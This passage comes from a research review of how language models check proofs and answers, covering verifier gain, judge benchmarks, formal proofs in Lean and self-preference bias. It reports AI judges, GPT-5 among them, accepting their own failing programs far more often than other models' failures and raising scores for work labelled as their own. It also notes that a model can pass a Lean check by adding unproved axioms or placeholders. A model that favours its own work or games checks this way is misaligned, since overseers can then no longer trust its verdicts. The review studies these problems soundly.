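| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 85.9 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 89.9 | 1.6 |

GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% and neither error rate above about 21%. Of the 29 models, 23 were general language models, and the weak ones among these accepted almost everything. The 23 ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some solving ability. The evidence is only a correlation, and models that solve more problems may also be better at reading long arguments.

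Good results on easier material did not carry over to Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the six models trained to score the steps of a solution, had the top score, 78.3, on an older benchmark for finding the first error. It scored 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

Many of the errors checkers missed were gaps in the argument. One solution showed that an equation holds at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. Another split a number into a whole part and a remainder but left out a case in which the whole part is even. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted both solutions.

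A checker's strength also depends on how long it reasons. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had a harmonic mean of 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. Pandit and colleagues tried to get a similar gain from the smaller gpt-oss-20B by sampling up to 16 quick verdicts and taking the majority for each step, but this barely helped.

The best prompt for finding the first error differed between models. Asking for a label on every step, rather than for the first error directly, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6.

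### What a high verification rate can hide

Pandit and colleagues also compared how well each of the three solution-writing models solved problems with how well it checked its own work. For every solution, they recorded the solve rate (the share of steps that were right) and the verification rate (the share of steps on which the model's own later verdict matched the human label). For all three models, the verification rate was higher than the solve rate on nearly every problem. They take this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

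However, a checker can pass this test with very little skill. If a share s of the steps is right and the checker has false rejection rate r and false acceptance rate a, the verification rate is

v = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)(1 − a).

A checker that accepts every step has r = 0 and a = 1, so its verification rate v equals the solve rate s, even though it catches no wrong steps. For v to exceed s, a checker only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

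The problem is worst when most steps are right. Suppose 90 of 100 steps are right, and a checker accepts all 90 but catches only two of the ten wrong ones. Its verification rate is 92%, above the solve rate of 90%, yet it misses 80% of the errors.

Similarly, in Hard2Verify, Llama 3.3 70B missed about 90% of the wrong steps. Its error rates imply that it still agreed with the human labels on 61% of all steps, which is more than the 58% it would have reached by accepting every step. Its verifier gain (the share of accepted steps that are right minus the share of all steps that are right) was only about two points.

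The result shows that models can recognise some of their own errors, but it does not show that they catch most of them. How many they catch also depends on which model wrote the solution. All three models found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at writing solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed a larger share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in those of the other models. A checker that works well today may therefore miss more errors once a stronger model writes the answers.

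### Grading complete proofs

For many uses, a developer needs one verdict on a whole proof. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected 272 university-level problems in ten subjects, had five models write proofs and had seven models grade them. Human experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the same proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. Both the experts and the models had a rubric for each problem that described what a good proof needed.

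The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the seven checkers with the experts. The two approximate figures were calculated from the published ones.

| Checker | Proofs passed (%) | False acceptance (%) | False rejection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | about 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 12.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | about 2.5 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancel. The experts would pass 677 of every 1,000 proofs. DeepSeek-V3 would reject 83 of those and accept 128 of the 323 that the experts would fail, so it would pass 722. Its total would differ from the experts' by only 45, even though it would judge 211 proofs wrongly.

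Some of these disagreements are about how good a proof must be to pass. A proof that the experts scored 0.75 counts as flawed, even though it may be mostly sound. But the same models were still lenient when Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a pass or fail, so the scoring scale doesn't fully explain the difference.

Grades were most inflated in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher. The models that wrote the proofs also did poorly there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, passed on 27.3% of the combinatorics problems and on all the differential equations problems. The inflation may arise because a model can't check what it can't solve. A simpler explanation is that a checker accepts the same share of flawed proofs in every subject, which would inflate grades most where flawed proofs are most common.

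Checkers could also be too harsh. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think these models penalised proofs for leaving out steps that a specialist would take for granted.

The study also tested whether more specific instructions would help. One rubric required sound reasoning and allowed steps that are obvious to an expert. The other followed the standards of a particular course and deducted marks for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' was 0.69 with the first rubric and 0.67 with the second. The average differences in score were 0.13 and 0.14, respectively.

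Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that better rubrics have limited value, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The experts used only the first rubric, so a model that followed the course rubric faithfully should have moved away from their scores. GPT-5.2 Pro hardly moved, which is good evidence that it made little use of the added restrictions. A rubric closer to the experts' own standards might still improve agreement.

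### The same proofs under three checkers

Changing the checker can have a much larger effect than changing the rubric. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had ten models write proofs for 200 problems, from middle school to undergraduate level. Three models then judged whether each proof was completely correct, without a reference solution. The table gives the percentage of proofs that each checker accepted for five of the ten proof-writing models.

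| Writer of the proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Doubao 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 59.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 37.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| o3 | 32.5 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| o1 | 14.0 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |

OpenAI's o3 was judged to have solved either a third of the problems or almost two thirds, depending on the checker. Doubao was a more lenient checker than DeepSeek-R1 for every model whose answers they checked except Qwen3-235B.

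The writers' ranking varied less between checkers than their scores did. The top six came in the same order under all three checkers. The order of the other four changed, but they were within one point of each other under Gemini. A score from a single checker can therefore show which of two models is better if the gap is large, but it is a poor estimate of how many proofs are right.

Guo and colleagues relied mainly on Gemini, the strictest of the three checkers. Its verdicts on 240 proofs had a correlation of 0.88 with human marks. Most of the disagreements came from Gemini being too strict, for instance when it rejected a proof for using a valid but unfamiliar theorem. They did not publish the same comparison for the other two checkers, so it is unclear how much of Doubao's higher scores came from accepting flawed proofs.

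### Cheap checkers with a reference solution

A reference solution makes a proof easier to check even when there is no final answer to match, because it shows which ideas the proof needs and which cases it has to cover. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested how strong a checker has to be when it has a reference solution. The test set contains 1,000 solutions to 30 olympiad problems, which experts graded from 0 to 7, with 6 or higher counting as a pass. Each checker received the problem, a reference solution and the candidate solution.

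The table shows how often the checkers agreed with the experts on pass or fail in a random sample of 200. GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and Gemma are cheap open-weight models. The prices are from May 2026.

| Checker | Agreement (%) | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0 | $0.70 |
| Majority of the three cheap models | 85.5 | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5 | $32.45 |
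| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5 | $0.71 |
| Reject everything | 71.5 | $0.00 |

GPT-OSS and DeepSeek did as well as the two frontier models, Claude and Gemini, at roughly 1% to 10% of the cost. The sample is too small to rank the top models, and GPT-OSS averaged only 85.1% over four runs. But Grayzel's statistical tests show with reasonable confidence that neither of the cheaper models is more than five points worse than Claude or Gemini.

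More reasoning helped only some models. GPT-OSS, tested on a separate sample, rose from 72% agreement at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest. Gemini scored 84.0% at both its default and high settings, although the high setting cost four times as much.

This result doesn't hold when the checker has no reference solution. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues (2026) in which cheap checkers without a reference were about 10% less accurate than frontier models. The most likely reason is that a checker without a reference has to solve more of the problem itself. The frontier models were also slightly better at ranking proofs by quality in the sample of 200, so they may still be worth the price when a developer needs grades and not only a pass or fail.

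### Requiring one, two or three acceptances

Grayzel also compared ways of combining the three cheap models on all 1,000 solutions. A majority vote passes a proof if at least two models accept it, and a unanimous vote passes it only if all three do. The false acceptance rates in the table follow from the published figures and the 341 solutions the experts passed.

| Rule | Agreement (%) | False acceptance (%) | False rejection (%) | Accepted proofs that are right (%) |
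|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 87.3 | 9.6 | 18.8 | 81.5 |
| GPT-OSS alone | 84.2 | 18.2 | 11.1 | 71.6 |
| Gemma alone | 80.1 | 27.8 | 4.7 | 64.0 |
| Majority vote | 86.3 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 74.4 |
| Unanimous vote | 87.9 | 6.8 | 22.3 | 85.5 |

The unanimous and majority votes agree with the experts about equally often but make different mistakes. A unanimous vote suits a developer who wants to accept as few flawed proofs as possible, for example when building a training set. A majority vote is better if rejecting a good proof is worse than accepting a flawed one.

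Requiring all three models to agree was a much weaker test than three independent checks would be, because the models tended to accept the same flawed proofs. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept a flawed proof about 0.5% of the time (0.096 × 0.182 × 0.278), but they did so 6.8% of the time. Adding Gemma changed one verdict out of 1,000, so requiring only DeepSeek and GPT-OSS to agree would have worked about as well.

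Most of the remaining false acceptances were borderline. The experts had given 32 of the 45 proofs a grade of 4 or 5, while the prompt offered the models only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

Grayzel predicted that the unanimous vote would have the highest agreement on the 600 solutions not used in earlier tests. It tied with the majority vote, but a larger share of the proofs it accepted were again right. The same happened on ProofBench, a separate set of 435 proofs, although the unanimous vote rejected 41.5% of the good ones there. The order of the individual models also reversed, with Gemma going from worst to best and DeepSeek from best to worst, so a developer should choose models by testing them on proofs like the ones they will check.

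All three votes can come from the same model. In the sample of 200, GPT-OSS's verdicts matched the experts' in 88.8% of cases when a proof counted as correct only if it passed all three separate runs, compared with an average of 85.1% for one run.

### Small and specialised selectors

Selecting an answer by agreement is easier for a model than checking answers, but very small models still struggle with it. Ahmed and Elafifi tested Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), as well as the small Qwen model described earlier. The table shows the percentage of 50 maths problems that each method got right, averaged over two runs. "Grouping" uses embeddings, as described earlier, but compares only the final answers.

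| Model | One sample | USC | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59 | 63 | 74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 | 29 | 52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19 | 20 | 29 |

These figures make USC look better than it is, because each figure for USC and grouping is the best result over six sample counts from 1 to 64. With one candidate, USC returns that candidate, so its best result can't be worse than a single sample. Even so, USC gained at most six points, while grouping gained between 10 and 29 from the same candidates. The right answers were among the candidates, often in the majority, but the small models could not identify them by reading the candidates.

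On open-ended prompts, where the candidates barely differed, neither method raised scores by more than 0.3 points on a ten-point scale with any of the three models.

Training a small selector to judge answers can help it. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that decides which steps of a multi-step AI task to check. The paper compares a general Llama model with a version trained to judge answers, both with 8 billion parameters. Each model either selected the candidate closest to the majority or merged the candidates into a new answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

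| Test | No selection | Select: general | Select: trained | Merge: general | Merge: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a text) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| HotpotQA | 74.5 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| GTA (use of tools) | 65.8 | 67.7 | 71.4 | 50.4 | 39.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 60.8 | 69.5 | 76.2 | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| MBPP (code) | 44.5 | 57.4 | 58.1 | 52.0 | 49.9 |

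The trained judge selected answers better than the general model for tools and code, and about as well on questions. Its largest gain, on HumanEval, was about 11 of 164 problems. But it was worse at writing merged answers for tools and code. Ro and colleagues suggest that training it to evaluate had weakened its ability to follow formatting instructions, which matters when a program has to run the output. A selector avoids this risk because it only has to name a candidate.

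### Judges trained on older answers

A trained judge learns from the answers of particular models, which developers soon replace with better ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this by sorting the models that write answers into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. On a large set of olympiad-style maths problems, the weaker models were right 17–26% of the time and the stronger ones 42–50%. The researchers then trained three open models, each by three methods, to pick the correct answer when shown one right and one wrong answer by the same model.

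All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers did worse at judging the stronger group's answers. This could be because their training was out of date, or because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, as they were in Hard2Verify.

Two other comparisons show that the match between a judge's training answers and the answers it later judges matters in itself. First, on the same test of the stronger group's answers, judges trained on that group's answers did better than judges trained on the weaker group's. The gain was small for judges that learned only by imitating good verdicts, but it reached 7.6 points for a 24-billion-parameter judge that learned from pairs of good and bad verdicts. Second, eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger group's answers did worse on the weaker group's answers than on the stronger group's. If the stronger group's answers were just harder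 to judge, the opposite should have happened.

The newly trained judges judged the weaker group's answers almost as accurately as the old judges did, and some did better, so replacing an old judge carried little risk. For two of the three models, training the old judge further on newer answers gave nearly the same accuracy on the stronger group's answers as training a new judge from scratch.

Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions missing from their training data, even when the same models wrote the answers. Testing a judge on familiar questions will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new ones. The experiments cover only choices between two answers, so accuracy may decline at a different rate over time when judges assess single answers.

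### Debate as help for a weak judge

Debate among other models can also support a weak judge. In the version Ro and colleagues use, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A judge then chooses among the revised answers.

In the earlier dice question, one model might defend the wrong answer, 1/11. Another could object that a 7 can arise in six ways and a 2 in only one, so the eleven possible sums are not equally likely. The judge then only has to check one small claim by counting, instead of finding the flaw itself. Debate could be especially useful for proofs with a missing case, because an opponent who names the case gives the judge something specific to check.

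This only works if one of the models detects the flaw and the judge can follow the objection. Models that make the same mistake won't object to it, and a weak judge may choose a confident wrong argument over a correct one that it can't follow.

Ro and colleagues include debate among five checking methods but don't measure how much it helps judges of different strengths. They report that more expensive methods were not reliably more accurate, and that additional checking sometimes lowered accuracy. In the most extreme case, checking multiplied the cost of a coding task by 53. A developer considering debate should first try spending the same budget on longer reasoning by the judge, which helped gpt-oss-120B a lot on Hard2Verify.

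### When a computer can check the proof

For some mathematical questions, a proof assistant such as Lean can check the reasoning, so no model has to judge it. Someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small, trusted program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The check is equally reliable whether a weak model, a strong model or a person wrote the proof. AI systems can write such proofs for difficult problems. Grayzel mentions AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

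The program can't confirm that the code matches the original question. Suppose a model formalises the "ab5" question as "how many pairs of digits a and b make a + b + 5 divisible by 3?" and proves that the answer is 33. The proof is valid, but the formalised question allows a to be 0. A three-digit number can't start with 0, so the right answer to the original question is 30.

The conventions of the language can also change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything can be proved from them. And if a question asks for all numbers with some property, a model could answer "the set of all numbers with that property" and prove it in one line.

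Someone therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the question. This equivalence check needs the same care as those in the previous section, but it is usually far shorter than checking the proof, because the reader has to understand only the theorem and the definitions it uses, not thousands of lines of argument. The reader should also have Lean list the assumptions the proof relies on, because a model can leave a gap by adding an unproved claim as an axiom or by using a placeholder.

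A formal proof also doesn't show whether a different proof written in prose is valid. It establishes that the theorem is true, but a written solution may still contain a serious gap, and only a formal version of the same argument would help grade it. Guo and colleagues propose an intermediate approach in which a model translates individual steps into Lean as it works and uses Lean's output to correct itself. Each translation then needs the same comparison with the original step.

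Formal proof cannot check a summary or a piece of advice, because neither can be stated as a theorem. Even in mathematics, writing a formal statement can take considerable work, which Gonzalez and colleagues give as the reason formal benchmarks have stayed small. Formal proof is most worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences and the question is short enough for a person to compare with its formal version.

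## When a model checks its own answers

The model that wrote an answer is often the most convenient checker, because the developer already has it running. But it may rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants, a tendency called self-preference. While checking, it may also repeat the mistake that produced the answer.

Suppose a model answers the earlier dice question with 1/11 because it treats the eleven possible sums as equally likely. If it makes the same assumption when it checks the answer, it will accept 1/11, whichever model wrote it. Self-preference is a different problem, in which a model gives its own solution a higher mark than an equally good one from another model. Hiding who wrote the answer may reduce self-preference, but it can't correct the wrong assumption about the dice.

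### Verifier gain

A developer can improve a model's answers by sampling one at a time until a checker accepts one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit as verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

Let p be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and a its false acceptance rate. The share of accepted answers that are right is pt / (pt + (1 − p)a), and subtracting p gives

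verifier gain = p(1 − p)(t − a) / (pt + (1 − p)a).

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 50 of 100 answers are right, it accepts 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 25 points over accepting every answer. If 90 are right, it accepts 81 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so about 96% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of only about 6 points.

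| Answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.0% | 15.0 points |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 points |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 points |

The share of right verdicts can be misleading here, as the verification rate can be in Hard2Verify. When 90% of the answers are right, a checker that accepts everything gives the right verdict 90% of the time, while the checker in the table does so only 88% of the time. Yet more than 90% of the answers the table's checker accepts are right.

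Verifier gain can also overstate what resampling achieves. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The formula still gives a gain of 25 points, but resampling leaves accuracy at 50%, because the model keeps giving wrong answers to the second half until the checker accepts them. The developer benefits only by leaving some questions unanswered.

Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain by using 12 models as both answerers and checkers, in all 144 possible pairings, with up to ten attempts per question. Verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This is good evidence that verifier gain can rank pairs of models, but a correlation doesn't show that it predicts the size of the improvement correctly.

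### Checking its own answers, its family's and other models'

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Two contain maths problems, and four test common sense, science or general knowledge. The other three are artificial tasks: Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The checkers received the question and the answer but no reference answer, and they reasoned before giving a verdict.

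The researchers compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Self-checking had the smallest gains, and models that were better at solving problems didn't gain more from it. Checking other families' answers had the largest potential gains. Better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers from their own family, including themselves, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

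A strong model gains less from checking its own answers than from checking those of other model families, partly because most of its own answers are already right. The other families' answers come from a mixture of models, many of them weaker, so there are more errors to catch. The checker in the table would gain 6 points on its own answers and perhaps 25 on the others, even if it judged them all in the same way.

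The false acceptance rates are better evidence of a real problem, because they are measured only on wrong answers. But a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any checker to find, as they were in Hard2Verify.

Lu and colleagues also used embeddings to measure how similar the models' solutions were. The more similar the two models' solutions, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Across the 108 pairs from different families, more similar pairs also tended to have lower gains. Similar models may also be similar in ability, so this doesn't fully isolate the cause. A cleaner test would give the same wrong answers to two checkers that solve problems equally well, only one of which resembles the model that wrote the answers.

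The benefit also depended on the task, with larger gains for maths, Sudoku and 3SAT than for questions about facts. To check a completed Sudoku, a model only has to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box. But if it has learned the wrong date for a battle, it will probably rely on the same date when it checks its answer.

### Why strong models gained so little

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models already check their work while they answer. Suppose a model's first draft is wrong on 40 of 100 questions, and it corrects 28 of these mistakes before it replies. Its own check missed the other 12, and a second check that works in the same way will miss them again.

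To test this idea, they searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which also gained more from a separate self-check.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the families differ in many other ways. A model can also write a phrase like "wait" without doing a useful check afterward. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses in which most of this apparent checking had little effect on the final answer.

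The result seems to contradict Song and colleagues (2025), who found that self-checking helps more when more computation is spent on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. But they studied older models, and only base models, which have had no training after that stage. Lu and colleagues found that later training in reasoning made Qwen models solve problems better but also accept more of their own wrong answers. More pretraining could therefore improve self-checking even if later training reduces the benefit of a separate check. Both studies found that self-checking helps with Sudoku but not with recalling facts.

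*Learning to Self-Verify* tested the relationship between solving and checking more directly by training three small Qwen2.5 models on maths, either to solve problems or to judge their own solutions. Training to solve did not bring a matching improvement in self-checking, but training to check made the models about as good at solving as training to solve did. On six maths tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% when trained to check and 38.9% when trained to solve, but the version trained to check wrote only about a quarter as much text.

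Models can therefore learn to check their own answers better. But the training used reference answers to decide which solutions were right, so these models did not learn to find their mistakes from their own judgement alone.

### Separating self-preference from quality

A model may give its own answers higher scores than other models' answers because its own really are better, so simply comparing the scores can't establish self-preference. If it gives itself 8 out of 10 and a weaker model 6, the two-point difference could be entirely fair.

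Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the model's verdicts with gold judgments, which stand in for the answers' true quality. If δ is the difference in quality between the model's answer and a rival's, and b is the model's bias towards its own, the chance that it prefers its own is σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An unbiased judge would prefer it with probability σ(δ). Their DBG score is the average of

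σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

over all questions. In practice, it is how often a model picks its own answer minus how often the gold judges pick it.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when judging them against those of Llama 3.1 70B. It chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, while the gold judges chose them 54.5% of the time, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which split its choices evenly, would instead suggest that Qwen favours its own answers.

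The gold judgments came from three other language models, so they can be wrong too. In a check on 100 questions, one model's answers won 66% of the time under the gold judgments and 63% of the time under human judgments. The two sets of judgments agreed on 74 questions, compared with about 54 expected by chance at these rates. The gold judgments are therefore useful for averages, but they can't establish a bias of two or three points.

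Weak judges are a bigger problem. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters had a DBG score of 41.7 points when paired with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. A judge that chose at random would also score high, so the smallest model's score isn't clear evidence of extreme self-preference. A random judge would pick the small model's answers half the time, and if the gold judges picked them 5% of the time, the DBG score would be 45 points.

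Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid this by first testing whether a model can judge at all. It has to pick the better answer in at least 80 of 100 pairs with a large difference in quality. They then show it pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, one of which it wrote, and count how often it picks its own. They subtract a baseline, which excludes the model's own answers, from this count. Across 20 models, they found that more capable models often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. Asking a model to compare the answers separately on each aspect of quality reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

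This method depends on recognising when two answers are equally good. Two strong models scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. But the two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average, so some pairs counted as equally good probably weren't.

### Tests with objective failures

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct. In IFEval, answers must follow simple rules, such as containing no commas. In LiveCodeBench, the answers are programs, and the judge has to predict whether each one passes a given test.

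For each of 12 judges, the study divided the judge's false acceptance rate on its own failures by its average rate on the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal, and a ratio of 2 means the judge wrongly accepts its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 |
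| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above 1 given the uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench, most were clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was extreme partly because it rarely accepted other models' failed answers. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

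Pombal and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 just writes wrong programs that are harder to recognise as wrong. They looked only at tests that both GPT-5's program and another model's program had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to accept its own program's failure as the other program's, depending on the other model. They separately grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio was above 7 in four of the five groups that contained failures of its own, and zero in the easiest of the five.

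Even these controls don't separate self-preference from a repeated mistake. If GPT-5 misunderstands a programming problem, it may write a program that solves the wrong problem and then, as judge, accept that program because of the same misunderstanding. Another model's program may fail the same test because of an error that GPT-5 can detect.

The researchers asked nine open models whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the programs that a judge correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not recognise. Recognising its own work may make a judge more lenient. But a judge might also be more likely to claim a program that it believes is correct, in which case that belief would explain both the claim and the acceptance.

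Pombal and colleagues also tested medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right, so they compared each judge with a panel of five models. Compared with how it scored other models, GPT-5 scored its own answers about four points out of 100 too high, which is enough to change a close ranking. Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overrate its own answers than other models' answers, so not every model favors its own.

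### The effect of being told who wrote an answer

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

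Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average preference for a judge's own selections fell to 0.003 points. That estimate leaves out two judges that gave nearly the same scores to everything. With them included, the estimate was 0.18 points in a simple statistical model, but the preference was not significant in a model that let the effect vary between judges.

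In the second experiment, the judges were told, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and it made almost no difference who had really made the selection. Some judges mainly raised the scores of work labelled as theirs, GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's, and most did both.

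A similar test with 90 research proposals found a smaller effect of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

These results support much of the objection that models only seem to favour themselves because their answers are better. Chae and colleagues also cite work by Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges being unsure which answer is better. But the objection can't explain why a label changes the score of an identical selection, which is a real bias towards a claimed author. It also can't explain why GPT-5 accepts its own failing programs much more often than other models' programs that fail the same tests. That may be self-preference, GPT-5 repeating the mistake it made when writing the program, or both.

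A developer's easiest precaution is to show the checker only the question and the answer in a new conversation. If the check takes place in the original conversation, the earlier turns show that the answer is the model's own, which may have the same effect as the label.

### Why several judges can make the same mistake

Using several models as judges may reduce self-preference, because most of them did not write the answer. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a majority vote of five judges on LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18. But a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that most of the judges make.

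Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, this is 9/4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

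The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single judge (71.8%). If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas with independent errors a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

Some of these questions have no clear answer, so the judges may reasonably disagree with most of the people. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. In a different task, picking the better of two answers, they were worth 1.99 votes.

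Models may share errors because they are trained on similar text and in similar ways. Choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to prevent this. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's test was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy at picking the better of two answers, but their error correlation was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. The average error correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was 0.07.

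Wrong labels could inflate the measured error correlation between accurate judges, because a wrong label makes all of them seem to err together. If three judges each err independently on 5% of questions and 3% of the labels are wrong, the measured correlation is about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among small open models, but those models make many more errors of their own.

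A panel with more effective votes isn't always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones, the panel had 3.83 effective votes and reached 91.5% accuracy. The three frontier models alone reached 93.3%. A developer should therefore choose judges by testing both their accuracy and their shared errors on labelled examples.

### What this means for universal self-consistency

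Self-preference can't decide the choice in USC when the selecting model wrote all the candidates, because it applies to them all equally. It could if the developer added candidates from other models.

Shared mistakes are a much greater risk for USC than occasional slips. Suppose a model misunderstands 20% of the questions and gives the same wrong answer to each of these every time. On the rest, each sample is right 90% of the time. A single sample is then right on 72% of all questions. With eight candidates, a USC selector that always finds the majority reaches almost 80%, because it removes nearly all the occasional slips. It can't go higher, because every candidate is wrong on the 20% the model misunderstands.

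A self-check won't help if the model misunderstands the question again. In this example, complete agreement is even a bad sign, because all eight candidates agree on every misunderstood question but on only 43% of the others. As a result, about 37% of the unanimous answers are wrong. Real models are less consistent in their mistakes, but repeated misunderstanding can still make their answers most uniform where they are wrong, a pattern Ding found in some of gpt-4.1's answers.

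### Consensus as a training signal

Developers can also use the consensus among a model's answers to train it when they have no reference answers. The model answers a question several times, and training makes the answers that match the consensus more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization, gives each answer a reward r and adjusts the model according to

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation.

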